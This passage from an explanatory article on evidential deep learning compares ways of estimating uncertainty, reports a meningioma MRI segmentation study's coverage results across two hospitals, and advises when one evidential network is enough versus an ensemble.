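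Wang got slightly better results by replacing the count as the target with a score for how well the predicted character agrees with a table of character statistics from the training text. Combining this strength with entropy lowered the average error rate from 0.297 to 0.295, while using the table's probabilities directly gave 0.240. Explicit supervision can give the strength a definite meaning, but the developer has to know beforehand which quantity would help with the decision, and may find it easier to use that quantity directly. Wang's models are also tiny, and it is unknown whether the approach would work in a full-sized language model.

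### A medical case: outlining brain tumours

Another option is to keep evidential training but use several networks. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) does this for meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours. Doctors track these tumours for years, so they need to know whether a change in measured volume is real growth or measurement error.

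The training data were 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients. Each of five evidential networks predicts a Beta distribution for every voxel, a small cube of the scan, over the probability that the voxel contains tumour. Combining the five predictions gives an outline of the tumour, a map of uncertain regions and a 95% interval for the tumour's volume. One version uses five networks of the same design, and the other mixes designs.

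Both versions drew accurate outlines. The median Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline (1 is a perfect match), was 0.95 for the identical designs and 0.93 for the mixed ones. An ensemble without evidential training also reached 0.93. Guennoun and colleagues checked how often the 95% interval contained the true volume, on 68 scans from their own hospital and on scans of 353 patients from another. The last column shows how well the interval's width predicted the volume error on the 68 scans (R², where 1 is perfect).

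| Method | Coverage, own hospital | Coverage, other hospital | Width and volume error, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, mixed designs | 93% | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| Evidential, identical designs | 87% | 60.6% | 0.53 |
| Dropout, two settings | 66–72% | 17.6–20.7% | 0.54–0.55 |

At the first hospital, the mixed ensemble's intervals had close to their stated coverage, while dropout's were much too narrow. The two ensembles differed by only four scans, which is weak evidence that mixing designs helps, although the other hospital's results also favor mixing. The mixed ensemble had the best coverage, but its interval widths had the weakest link to volume error, so it was not the best at identifying the worst volume estimates.

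The most important results come from the other hospital, where the outlines stayed accurate, with median Dice scores of 0.92 and 0.93, but more than a quarter of the true volumes fell outside the mixed ensemble's intervals, over five times the stated rate. A doctor who relied on these intervals would see apparent growth too often. Software had removed the skull from that hospital's scans, which may account for part of the drop in coverage.

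The study supports using five evidential networks instead of dropout. It has no coverage figures for an ensemble without evidential training or for a single evidential network, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from evidential training and how much from having five networks.

### When one evidential network is enough

The options differ mainly in what they need during training and at prediction time.

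| Option | Networks trained | Passes per input | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single evidential network | 1 | 1 | A tuned penalty weight |
| Prior Network | 1 | 1 | Suitable unfamiliar data |
| Posterior Network | 1, plus flows | 1 | Features that separate unfamiliar inputs |
| Distillation, as tested | 101 | 1 | Stored outputs of the other networks |
| Dirichlet fitted to an ensemble | M | M | Nothing further |
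| Dirichlet fitted to dropout | 1 | 100 | A network trained with dropout |
| Supervised evidence | 1 | 1 | A measurable target |
| Evidential ensemble | 5 | 5 | A tuned penalty weight |

A single evidential network can be enough for ranking inputs on a fixed task. Suppose a clinic has time to recheck 200 of the 2,000 scans it processes each week. It only needs to find the 200 scans with the most uncertain predictions, so it doesn't matter whether their vacuity is 0.3 or 0.03. The clinic can test the ranking on its own past scans, and the result should hold as long as the scanner, the patients and the image preparation stay the same. The clinic should also test an ordinary softmax network this way, ranking the scans by entropy.

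A single network is not enough when the size of the uncertainty affects the decision, as with an interval for a tumour's volume or a rule for when to stop collecting labels. It is also a poor choice when inputs will come from new sources, or when there are many classes and unfamiliar inputs must be caught. In these cases, an ordinary ensemble of about five networks is the sensible first step. Distillation is worthwhile only if running all five is too slow or the system will make a very large number of predictions. Even an ensemble needs local data. Before using the tumour intervals, the second hospital would have to check them against some of its own expert outlines and widen them until they contained the stated share of the outlined volumes.
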